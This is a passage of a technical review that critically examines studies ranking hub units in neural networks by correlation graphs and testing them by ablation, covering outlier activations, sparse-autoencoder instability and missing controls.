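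When Horta and colleagues removed units in order, the damage followed PageRank in all three networks but followed degree in only one. This difference is unexpected because PageRank is usually close to strength in an undirected graph. They point out that a unit can have a low degree and still a high PageRank. For example, a graph could contain a group of 50 units that all share edges with one another and a star in which a central unit has an edge to each of five outer units, with a single edge joining one outer unit to the group. The star's centre has 5 edges and each unit in the group has at least 49, but the centre's PageRank is about twice that of a typical unit in the group. However, such a centre lies in a sparse part of the graph, whereas the high scores in the drawing appeared in the dense parts, so the difference between the two rankings remains unexplained.

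The modules are easier to interpret than the hubs because the output classes are nodes too. In the clothing graph, one module contained T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, another contained trousers and dresses, and a third contained shoes and bags. In the photo graph, vehicles formed one module and animals formed two. This grouping is weaker evidence about the hidden units than it seems, because the outputs alone could produce much of it. Two output classes correlate whenever the classifier tends to score both high on the same images.

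The animal modules also show that a division can be arbitrary. When Horta and colleagues changed a setting to favour larger modules, the two animal modules merged, but the reported modularity stayed at 0.489. A unit with edges spread evenly over the two modules would change from connector to provincial after the merge.

Gross and Spieker applied the method to networks that choose actions. Their main example controls a simulated taxi that must deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. A model checker, a program that works through the states the taxi can reach, supplied 12 states as inputs for the goal of finishing one job and 206 for finishing two. The neuron with the highest PageRank was in the first hidden layer for one job and in the third for two. They also split the 206 states by how much the choice of action mattered. In the 22 critical states the top neuron was in the fourth layer,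 and in the other 184 it was in the third.

Twelve states are too few to support this comparison. Even with 12 independent data points, two unrelated units correlate beyond ±0.58 about one time in twenty, and the successive states of one taxi ride aren't independent. The top neuron could therefore easily change between goals even if the network handled both the same way. The modules, which depend on many correlations, overlapped by about 97% between the two goals.

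Another problem with the ranking of input features for the first job is that two of the top inputs are constant over most of the 12 states. The top inputs were the fuel level, one coordinate of the passenger's destination, and the number of completed jobs. The first passenger always has the same destination, and the job count stays at zero until that passenger gets out. The correlations for these two inputs must therefore come from the few states at the end, if these inputs vary at all.

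### The same hubs in every input

Zheng and colleagues provide much stronger evidence that a hub ranking can reflect more than noise. For two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, they averaged the correlation graphs of many texts and picked the 50 units with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these units were also hubs in the graph of every individual text.

Chance can't explain why the same hubs recur. The smaller model has 896 units in each layer, so two random top-50 lists would share about three units, and almost no unit would stay on the list across thousands of texts. The source of the texts is unclear, because the paper names OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, but the figure caption names MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Exam questions share a fixed layout, which could help the same hubs recur.

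The units that Zheng and colleagues call neurons are coordinates of the hidden state. Each layer adds to the values from earlier layers, so a unit that is a hub in a middle layer may have become one several layers earlier. The paper gives no formula for degree, which could be a sum of edge weights or a count of edges above a threshold.

Their comparison of subjects is less convincing evidence of a common structure. They averaged the graphs for each of ten exam subjects and found that every pair of averages correlated above 0.9. Mathematics, physics and engineering exceeded 0.98 with one another and stayed below 0.95 with law. Averaging makes graphs look more alike, because it removes whatever is particular to one text. If the graphs of any two texts correlated at only ρ, the averages of two sets of M texts would correlate at

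$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)/M}$$

With a ρ of 0.1 and 100 texts per subject, the result is 0.92. The recurrence of individual hubs doesn't have this weakness, because Zheng and colleagues checked it text by text.

The graphs also differ between texts. A simple linear model explained 86% of the variation in how well Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted a text when it used the full correlation matrix, and 42% when it used the units' activations. This comparison gives the graph an advantage, because the matrix contains about 401,000 different correlations, while the activations are only 896 numbers. We can also learn little about hubs from this result, because if a unit is a hub in every text, its hub status can't distinguish one text from another, although the strength of its correlations might.

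He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, looked for recurring hubs in three models that take both images and text. They defined a unit's degree as the sum of its absolute correlations with other units, computed over all tokens of one image and question. For each input, they took the top 1% of units in a layer and measured how often each unit appeared in this group. Hubs by degree recurred more than the units with the highest activation, and more than hubs computed from the image tokens alone or the text tokens alone. Recurrence was highest in the middle layers.

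This study shares two of its four authors, Zhuo and Zheng, with the language-model study, so it isn't an independent replication. Its recurrence test also used similar inputs, all photos of six sports with questions about them, so the hubs may not recur on other kinds of input.

### One extreme token

A unit can rank high in every input simply because every input contains the same contrast between tokens. A single token may produce this contrast. Language models often have a few coordinates that take very large values on one or two tokens, frequently the first. Researchers call these values massive activations and call coordinates with unusually large values outlier dimensions.

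One such token can dominate a Pearson correlation. Suppose two units vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, except on one of L tokens, where they take the values a and b. Their correlation is then about

$$r=\frac{ab}{\sqrt{(a^2+L)(b^2+L)}}$$

| Values on the one token | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 100 and 5 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 and 1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
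| 5 and 5 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Two units that are unrelated on 255 tokens look like near copies if both take extreme values on the remaining one. This alone would not turn a handful of extreme units into hubs. If five of 896 units reach 100 and the rest take ordinary values, each of the five gains only about 3.9 in strength from the other four. In a real layer, hundreds of ordinary correlations could easily outweigh that.

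The explanation works much better if the token is at least mildly unusual for the whole layer. If one coordinate reaches 100 and the other 895 reach 5, that coordinate has a strength of about 264 in a text of 256 tokens, and each of the others has about 80. Strength then ranks the coordinates by how extreme they are on that one token, relative to how much they usually vary. The first token is a natural candidate because no text precedes it. Every text has a first token, so the same coordinates could lead the ranking every time.

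Neither group reports whether its hubs are outlier dimensions. Zheng and colleagues cite *All Bark and No Bite*, a 2021 paper by Timkey and van Schijndel about "rogue dimensions" in language models, but as an example of sparsity in neural networks.

Outlier dimensions should have high activations, but the lower recurrence of high-activation units may still be consistent with the outlier-dimension explanation. It depends on how the researchers measured activation. If they averaged it over 256 tokens, a single value of 100 would add only 0.39 to a unit's average, so a unit that stayed near 2 throughout would rank far above a unit with one such spike. Pearson correlation ignores the steady unit's high level but gives the spike a lot of weight. Ranking by activation and ranking by correlation could therefore pick different units even if every hub were an outlier dimension.

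Recomputing the ranking without the first token, or with Spearman's rank correlation as Horta et al. did, would test whether a single extreme token causes the ranking. Under Spearman's correlation, the two units that both reach 100 would correlate at only about 0.01. If the same coordinates still led the ranking, a single extreme token could not be the cause. He et al. identify some hubs by number, such as coordinate 62 in layer 11 of InternVL3-1B, so anyone with the model can look up their values.

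### Other contrasts that every input shares

The results for vision-language models have another possible explanation, which doesn't require extreme values. The full graph mixes image tokens with text tokens. Suppose 90% of the tokens come from the image, and two coordinates vary independently within each type but are four standard deviations higher on text than on images. Their correlation is then 0.59 in the full graph and zero in the image-only and text-only graphs.

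Coordinates that distinguish text from images would therefore be hubs in the full graph for every input, but not in the separate graphs. This matches the reported pattern, in which hubs of the full graph recur most. Some of the difference could also be noise, because the separate graphs use fewer tokens and a question about a photo may contain only a few words. He and colleagues could separate these effects by subtracting each coordinate's text average from its text values, and its image average from its image values, before computing the full graph.

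In a text-only model, position in the passage could have the same effect. If two coordinates are otherwise independent but both drift steadily upwards by four standard deviations between the first token and the last, they correlate at 0.57. Differences between kinds of token that appear in all ordinary writing, such as punctuation and words, could also have this effect.

The hubs could still be important to the model, since later layers may rely on a coordinate that marks the first token or separates text from images. But this explanation would change how to interpret their recurrence. Zheng and colleagues interpret their stable hubs as a "default network", by analogy with the brain, in which the same units play dominant roles whatever the input. A set of coordinates that all respond to the start of a text would also appear as stable hubs, even though they coordinate nothing.

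### Bridges between learned features

Graphs of sparse features may contain a more interesting kind of hub, a concept that links different topics. Winnicki and colleagues built such a graph from a biology textbook and describe "bridge concepts" between neighbouring topics. In the main text they give examples, such as a short corridor of linked features with a label on each edge, rather than the top-ranked concepts.

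Researchers seem to use betweenness rarely for artificial networks, even though it would be the obvious way to rank bridges. Horta and colleagues used degree and PageRank, Gross and Spieker used PageRank, and both studies of recurring hubs used degree. The objections to shortest paths therefore don't apply to these rankings, but those to strength all do to some extent.

How researchers prepare the graph strongly affects which concepts look like bridges. Winnicki and colleagues first compared the biology textbook with a history book and a geology book to remove features that aren't specific to biology. They shortlisted features that were common in the biology text, more typical of it than of the other books, or concentrated in particular chapters. This filtering makes the graph readable, but it is most likely to remove the most general features, which would link the most topics. It also weakens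 their finding that the graph reproduces the book's chapters, because they used concentration in particular chapters as one criterion for including features, even though they didn't use chapters to arrange the graph.

The size of the text unit also affects which features are connected. Winnicki and colleagues built graphs from sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. If two features each appear in chapters 3 and 7 and nowhere else, but never in the same sentence, their Jaccard index is 0 in the sentence graph and 1 in the chapter graph. So a feature could be isolated in the sentence graph but highly connected in the chapter graph.

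The Jaccard index's normalisation, which stops punctuation features from dominating the ranking, also limits the strength of features for general concepts. According to Winnicki and colleagues, earlier graphs of this kind by Clarke and colleagues contain hub-and-spoke groups, in which one feature connects to many others. Suppose the hub of such a group is a general feature for organs that is active in 40 sentences, and the spokes are ten features for specific organs, each active in a different four of those sentences. Each edge has a weight of 4/40 = 0.1, so the general feature has a strength of 1. A feature with two near-duplicates could reach 1.8 from two edges.

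### Dependence on the trained dictionary

The nodes of a feature graph come from a sparse autoencoder that researchers train separately from the model. A second autoencoder, trained on the same activations, can divide the same information differently. For example, one may learn a single feature for cell division that is active in 60 sentences, while another learns two features that are each active in half of those sentences. A DNA feature active in the same 60 sentences has a Jaccard index of 1 with the single feature and 0.5 with each of the two narrower ones. With a threshold of 0.6, the DNA feature is connected to the cell division feature in the first graph but to neither of the two in the second. Atlas size causes the same problem in brain graphs.

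*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines another source of instability. Many autoencoders keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. The public autoencoders Li used for one small model keep 16 of 32,768 features. Some features always fall just below the cut-off, and a slight change in the activations can lift them above it.

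Li set one feature to zero and compared which features the next layer's autoencoder selected before and after. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five pairs of public autoencoders. When it changed, the features that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the total squared change in feature values. In a pair that instead keeps every feature with a positive score, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%.

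Some of this change comes from the autoencoder, not the model. When Li translated the entering and leaving features back into the hidden state, the change they implied was larger than the one the model had made. Li also trained autoencoders from six random starting points. If each autoencoder kept only its own selected features, much of a graph was lost when it was transferred from one autoencoder to another. The lost part was on features just below the cut-off.

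Li's graphs are attribution graphs, whose edges predict how changing one feature would affect features at the next layer. Co-occurrence graphs have the same risk wherever they count a feature as absent because it fell just below a cut-off. Resampling the texts can't reveal the problem, because every resample uses the same autoencoder. Before claiming that a concept is a hub, a researcher should therefore check that a matching feature also ranks high with a second autoencoder.

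### Hub features in a model of single cells

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, counted effects instead of correlations in Geneformer, a model that learns from measurements of gene activity in individual cells and treats genes as tokens. Kendiukhov set each of 4,065 features at layer 5 to zero in turn, and drew an edge from it to each feature in three later layers whose change was large and consistent enough across 20 cells.

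These edges have a direction and record the result of an intervention. A feature with many edges affects many others, which a correlation graph could not show. But information may not have to pass through that feature, and the model's output may not depend on it.

The procedure found 1,393,850 edges. Features had 343 outgoing edges on average, with a median of 284 and a maximum of 2,138. The 72 features with more than 1,000 outgoing edges make up 1.8% of the features and account for between 6% and 7% of the edges. Kendiukhov compares this distribution to scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have vastly more edges than the rest, and suggests that a small number of hubs act as major bottlenecks. The edges are less concentrated than this comparison implies.

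The top two hubs carry labels for reducing gene expression and for a stage of cell division. Eight of the top 20 have no biological label. Kendiukhov presents these eight as evidence that earlier work was biased towards well-understood features, and a study that traced only labelled features would have missed them. But the hubs lack labels no more often than other features do, since about 46% of all features have none and 20 chosen at random would include about nine without a label.

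Kendiukhov had traced 30 labelled features in an earlier study and found far more edges for each:

| | Earlier study | Exhaustive study |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers examined | 12 | 3 |
| Mean edges per feature | 1,737 | 343 |
| Mean edges per feature and layer | 145 | 114 |

Labelled features have five times as many recorded connections as typical ones mostly because their connections were counted across twelve layers rather than three. In the exhaustive study, the average feature had 171 edges to layer 6, 109 to layer 11 and 63 to layer 17. If the layers in between follow the same trend, an average feature would have about 1,330 edges across all twelve. The labelled features exceed this by about 30%, but this difference may not be real, because the two studies used different numbers of cells. Effect sizes measured on 20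 cells are noisier than those measured on 200, so a different share of them will cross any fixed cut-off by chance.

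## Ablation studies in artificial networks

Researchers can disable any unit of an artificial network, leave the rest intact and rerun the same inputs. This avoids the severed fibres and slow recovery that complicate lesion studies of the brain. But an ablation can do damage for reasons unrelated to the unit's position in a correlation graph.

### Zeroing the top 1% in language models

Zheng and colleagues tested hubs in five sizes of Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In a middle layer of each model, they set 1% of the hidden-state coordinates to zero at every token, which is about 9 units in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, whose questions have four possible answers. Zeroing random units reduced accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the units with the highest activation reduced it by at least 20%. Zeroing the units with the highest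 degree did the most damage in every model:

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Drop after zeroing hubs | Intact accuracy if the drop ends at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45.4% | 46% |
| 1.5 | 57.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 65% |
| 7 | 66.6% | 75% |
| 14 | 69.8% | 83% |

The drop grows with model size, which could suggest that larger models depend more on their hubs. This interpretation depends on whether the figures are percentages of the original accuracy or percentage points, which Zheng and colleagues don't specify. A separate result for the 1.5-billion model helps to settle this. When they removed a quarter of its units, accuracy fell by 11.73% and ended just above 51%. If the drops are relative, the intact model scored about 58%, and zeroing the hubs cut that by 57.5% to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. If they are in percentage points, the intact model scored about 63%,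 and zeroing the hubs left 5% or 6%. A model could score that far below guessing only if it mostly stopped giving valid answers.

The relative reading is more plausible. The last column of the table shows the accuracies before ablation that it would imply if all five models fell to guessing level. These rise steadily with model size, as expected. If so, the larger drops mean only that better models had more accuracy to lose.

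A score at guessing level also doesn't show what the hubs were doing, because a model would score about 25% whether it had lost its factual knowledge or could no longer process language. The researchers zeroed all 51 hubs in the largest model together, so the experiment doesn't show whether all of them matter or only one or two.

The comparison with high-activation units is more informative. In the largest model, zeroing hubs caused a 95.5% larger drop than zeroing high-activation units, if that is what the paper's "relative performance drop" means. On that reading, the model lost about 36% of its accuracy when high-activation units were zeroed, so it stayed well above chance. Zheng and colleagues also found that zeroing hubs hurt performance more than zeroing high-activation units in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images and text, when it had to count objects in computer-generated scenes.

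They also searched for units with specialised effects by fixing one unit at a time at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Fixing unit 894 in layer 12 of the smallest model changed the output 3.57 times as much for science and engineering questions as for social science questions. They call it a "STEM neuron" but do not say that it is a hub. A search over many units will also find some large ratios by chance. If fixing any unit changed an average of five answers in each group, about 40 of the 896 units in one layer would still reach a ratio of 3.57 or more. The model may also be less certain of its answers to science questions, in which case almost any disturbance would change more of them.

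### Removing the least connected units

If high-degree units matter most, a model should still work without its low-degree ones. Zheng and colleagues tested this in a middle layer of the two smallest models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the 10% of units with the lowest degree reduced accuracy by 2.86%, and zeroing 25% reduced it by 11.73%. Accuracy stayed above chance until half the units were zeroed. By comparison, WANDA, an established activation-based pruning method, left accuracy at only 30% after removing a quarter of the units.

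These results don't show that low-degree units matter less than average. Removing the lowest 10% lowered accuracy by 0.29% for each 1% of units removed, while randomly removing 1% of units lowered it by "less than 1%", which could be the same amount. A useful comparison would remove 10% or 25% of the units at random while leaving the top hubs in place. A random tenth of the smallest model's layer has a 61% chance of including at least one of its nine top hubs, so random pruning could do more damage just because it sometimes removes one.

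### Hubs ranked separately for each input

In two vision–language models, He and colleagues re-ranked the units for each image and question, then zeroed the top 1%. Zeroing units chosen by degree again reduced accuracy more than zeroing units chosen by activation or at random, both on questions about photos and on counting objects.

This procedure chooses and tests the units on the same input, so it doesn't show that one fixed set of hubs matters for all inputs. The sets chosen for different inputs probably overlap a lot, because the same hubs recur so often. Choosing the hubs on one set of inputs and testing them on another would show whether a fixed set matters across inputs.

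The results come from the layer where each model was most sensitive, layer 11 in InternVL3-1B and layer 0 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so they show the largest effects rather than typical ones. Layer 0 is a surprising place for the most important hubs, because He and colleagues found that hubs recur most consistently in the middle layers. The hubs that recur most are therefore not necessarily the ones whose loss does the most damage. Losing hubs at layer 0 may do more damage because the resulting error passes through every later layer.

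He and colleagues also multiplied the activity of one hub in InternVL3-1B and five in Qwen2.5-VL-3B by different factors. Even small changes substantially reduced accuracy, and increases did about as much harm as decreases. They conclude that these hubs work only within a narrow range of activity.

They do not report scaling any other units for comparison, and scaling changes large values most. Multiplying by 1.1 moves a value of 100 to 110, but a value of 1 only to 1.1. Multiplying by 0.9 moves each equally far in the other direction. If the damage depends only on how far a value moves, units with large values will be sensitive to scaling in both directions, whether or not they are hubs.

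### Replacing one unit's activity with another's

He and colleagues then tested an edge instead of a single unit. They took a strongly linked pair of hubs and replaced the activity of one with its partner's activity, the partner's activity multiplied by −1, or random values. Substituting the partner's activity did little harm and sometimes slightly improved accuracy. Random values did moderate harm, and the negated activity did the most, especially in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They interpret this as evidence that the relationship between the two units matters for the model.

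The same order would appear if only the size of the change mattered. Suppose both units have a standard deviation of 1 and the same mean, and correlate at r. Replacing one with the other changes its value by 2(1 − r) on average, measured as a squared difference. If the mean is zero, negating the partner's activity gives 2(1 + r), and independent random values give 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the changes are:

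| Replacement | Both units have mean 0 | Both units have mean 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's activity | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Partner's activity, negated | 3.8 | 39.8 |

A better test would be to negate both units at once, which leaves their correlation unchanged but moves both values a long way. Negating both should do less harm than negating one if the model depends mainly on the two units agreeing, and more harm if the distance the values move matters.

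### Groups that share a signal

Correlated units can also be removed as a group without ranking them individually. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis from fMRI research. This method describes the recordings as mixtures of a few underlying signals that are as statistically independent as possible. The units with strong weights on one signal form a "functional network".

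Their units were the outputs of the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token separately and adds the result to the hidden state. Zeroing such an output removes what one layer adds to a coordinate, whereas Zheng and colleagues zeroed the hidden-state coordinate itself, which also removes everything earlier layers added to it.

GPT-2 has 9,216 of these outputs. Liu and colleagues zeroed ten functional networks one at a time and measured how well the model sorted news articles into four topics. Its intact accuracy was 86.1%:

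| Network | Units zeroed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36 | 57.5% |
| 2 | 21 | 66.4% |
| 9 | 15 | 67.5% |
| 8 | 55 | 70.4% |
| 10 | 72 | 84.7% |
| 7 | 15 | 84.8% |
| The other four | 29 to 57 | 83.9% to 85.4% |

Zeroing a random 15% of all units left accuracy at 84.9%. Four of the networks therefore contain units that the model needs for this task. Zeroing any of the other six did little damage, although their units also share a signal, so strong shared activity alone doesn't predict how much a group matters. Network 10 has nearly five times as many units as network 9, but zeroing it lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points instead of 18.6.

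The same few units may be responsible for the effects of all four damaging networks. The ten networks have 366 members in total, but Liu and colleagues state that together they cover less than 2% of the model's units, or at most 184. If both figures refer to the same networks, many units belong to more than one.

In two larger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B, zeroing ten networks reduced accuracy to zero or near zero on most tasks. On a task with two possible answers, where guessing would give about 50%, Qwen's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 0%. The model had evidently stopped producing usable answers, so the result provides little evidence of what the networks contribute to the task. The main text reports a random control only for GPT-2.

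Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-2 with only the units in functional networks kept and all others zeroed. Keeping 830 units was enough for 84.6% accuracy on the news task, and keeping 1,606, or 17% of the total, restored the full model's 86.1%. This suggests that the model can do the task with a small part of its MLP outputs. Keeping random sets of the same size would show whether the choice of units matters.

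Some other results from this test are less convincing. When the models judged whether sentences were grammatical, Qwen and ChatGLM both scored exactly 69.13% with four different numbers of networks kept. Each model most likely gave the same answer for every sentence.

### Units that can replace one another

A unit can matter even if removing it alone does nothing, because other units may take over its role. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, provide an example from Llama-3.1-8B, using individual MLP neurons as units. For ten million prompts, they estimated each neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that neuron. They linked neurons that were often among the five most influential in their layers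 for the same prompts, then divided this graph into modules, which they call communities.

They tested the communities on new prompts by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after an ablation. If p_t is the intact model's probability for token t and q_t is the probability after the ablation, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\parallel q)=\sum_t p_t\,\log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

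The divergence between the intact and ablated models' output distributions is zero if ablation changes nothing. If the intact model is certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means that ablation has roughly halved that token's probability, and a divergence of 5 means that the probability has fallen below 1%. The divergence keeps rising after accuracy has fallen to chance, so researchers can use it to compare ablations that both destroy a model's performance.

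One community contains six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". Removing it gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers switched off:

| Neurons of the community left active | Mean divergence |
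|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron produces most of the group's effect when it is the only one left, but removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. A researcher who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six matters. But in another community, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

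Redundancy is especially relevant to hubs because near-duplicate units correlate strongly with one another. Suppose a layer of 896 units contains six interchangeable units that correlate strongly with one another and with little else, and the model works as long as one of them remains. If their mutual correlations give them the highest degrees in the layer, zeroing the top nine units removes all six and the model fails. A random set of nine would almost never include all six, so zeroing the hubs would do far more damage than zeroing random units, even though the six form a tight group on the edge of the graph. Researchers could test this explanation by removing other complete groups of correlated units that are the same size but rank lower.

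Shilov and colleagues include a similar control in their overall results. Their communities could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. When they shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the size of every community and the number of times each neuron appeared, this fell to about 3%. How neurons are grouped therefore matters in addition to their individual influence.

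These experiments didn't test hubs, however, because Shilov and colleagues excluded 17 "always on" neurons before testing the communities. These neurons ranked among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, which makes them the closest equivalent of hubs in the data, and the tests of whole layers left them active. The edges also come from estimated influence on the output, so the method's success doesn't show that it would work on correlation graphs.

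They also found that communities built from activation alone did slightly worse than the shuffled ones. If activation is an equally poor guide to importance in hidden-state coordinates, then requiring hubs to do more damage than high-activation units is not a very demanding test.

### States that the network never reaches

Zeroing neurons can do damage just by giving later layers an unfamiliar input, and the damage doesn't always grow with the number of neurons removed. Removing only the six-neuron community gave a median divergence of 4.99, but removing all but four of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the same layers gave 3.15. Removing only the six may have done more harm because the remaining neurons kept pushing the prediction in directions that the six would normally have balanced.

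Zeroing a large coordinate can also disturb every other coordinate. Many language models rescale the hidden state before each layer by dividing every value by the root mean square of all the values. Suppose that at one token a coordinate has the value 100 and the other 895 have a typical size of 1. The root mean square is about 3.5. Zeroing the large coordinate lowers the root mean square to about 1, so after rescaling the other coordinates are about 3.5 times as large as before. The damage might come from this change rather than from the loss of the coordinate's information. This would matter a great deal if the hubs are outlier coordinates, which has not been tested in these models.

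A better replacement value can avoid part of the problem. For a unit with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average squared change in its value is:

| Replacement | Average squared change | With μ = 8 and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | μ² + σ² | 65 |
| The unit's own mean | σ² | 1 |
| Its value at a random other token | 2σ² | 2 |

Replacing a unit's activation with its mean is also the best test of a correlation hub, because the mean doesn't affect the unit's degree. If zeroing a hub ruins the model's performance but fixing it at its mean does not, the damage comes from losing the mean rather than the correlations.

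If a coordinate has one extreme value at the start of each text, replacing its values with their mean over all tokens isn't good enough, because that mean is close to zero and the extreme value would still be lost. Replacing each value with the mean for its position, or with the value at the same position in another text, would keep the extreme value.

Bleher proposes a more thorough solution. Zeroing a unit usually creates a pattern of activity that no real or possible input could produce. He instead changes the input gradually until the chosen unit's activity disappears, which keeps the network in states it can reach, and records which other units change.

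Changing the input avoids impossible states, but it also changes other units directly, so Bleher's method no longer isolates the effect of one unit. In a small network that he designed by hand, the method found links in both directions between first-layer neurons and the later neuron they feed into. Signals in this network only travel forwards, so the later neuron can't influence the earlier ones. The backward links show that the neurons respond to the same feature, which is much closer to what a correlation measures.

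### Damage without centrality

Even with a good replacement value, hubs may do more damage because they vary more. If w_i is the list of weights through which later units read unit i, zeroing it changes their combined input by an average squared amount of

$$(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)\,\lVert w_i\rVert^2$$

This formula contains no correlations, so two units with the same mean, variance and size of outgoing weights disturb the next step equally, wherever they are in the graph.

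High-variance units are nevertheless often hubs. Suppose each unit's activity is a shared signal multiplied by a gain, plus independent noise, and the signal and noise each have a variance of 1. Two units with a gain of 0.5 have a variance of 1.25 and correlate at 0.2. Two units with a gain of 3 have a variance of 10 and correlate at 0.9. The high-gain units have the highest degree, and if the outgoing weights are equal, zeroing one of them also causes a disturbance with eight times the variance. An ablation would seem to confirm that degree identifies important units, even though variance alone would identify the same ones.

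The functional networks of Liu and colleagues may have a similar bias. Their method, as described, centres each unit's activity but doesn't scale all units to the same variance. A unit's squared weights on the underlying signals then sum to at most its variance, so only units with enough variance can have weights above a high threshold.

To test whether a hub's degree explains the damage from ablating it, researchers can pair each hub with a low-degree unit that has a similar mean, variance and size of outgoing weights, and compare the damage from ablating each. For a hidden-state coordinate, the outgoing weights include those of every later layer that takes it as input. If no low-degree unit has a variance as high as the hubs', matching can't separate the effect of degree from that of variance, and the researcher should say so.

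Matching individual units does not control for one effect of ablating them as a group. If 51 units with a variance of 1 all push later layers in the same direction and have pairwise correlations of 0.8, zeroing them together causes a squared disturbance 41 times as large as zeroing 51 uncorrelated units. This extra damage depends on how strongly the removed units correlate with one another, not on how central they are in the rest of the graph.

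### Controls used so far

The main controls that separate these explanations are listed below. A dash means that the main text of the paper reports no such test.

| Control | Zheng and colleagues | He and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random units | Yes | Yes | GPT-2 only | Yes |
| High-activation units | Yes | Yes | – | Only as another way to find groups |
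| Mean or resampled values | – | – | – | – |
| Other replacement values | Fixed values, single units | Scaled, partner's, negated, random | – | – |
| Units matched on variance and norm | – | – | – | Matched on layer and frequency instead |
| Outlier coordinates excluded | – | – | – | – |
| Units chosen on separate data | Not stated | Not for the zeroing test | Not stated | Yes |
| Betweenness against degree | – | – | – | – |

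Outlier coordinates are easy to exclude from an ablation. A researcher can leave the few coordinates with the most extreme values intact, zero the next 1% by degree, and compare the result with zeroing units matched on variance. If the large drop in performance disappears, the outliers caused it.

Comparing betweenness with degree needs more care, because many units may rank high on both. The informative units are those in the top 1% by only one of the measures. In Horta and colleagues' image classifiers, the damage followed PageRank more consistently than degree, which shows that the choice of measure can matter. For betweenness, the researcher would also have to fix the threshold and the conversion from correlations to lengths before the ablation. Otherwise, the researcher could try several versions and report the one whose top units do the most damage.
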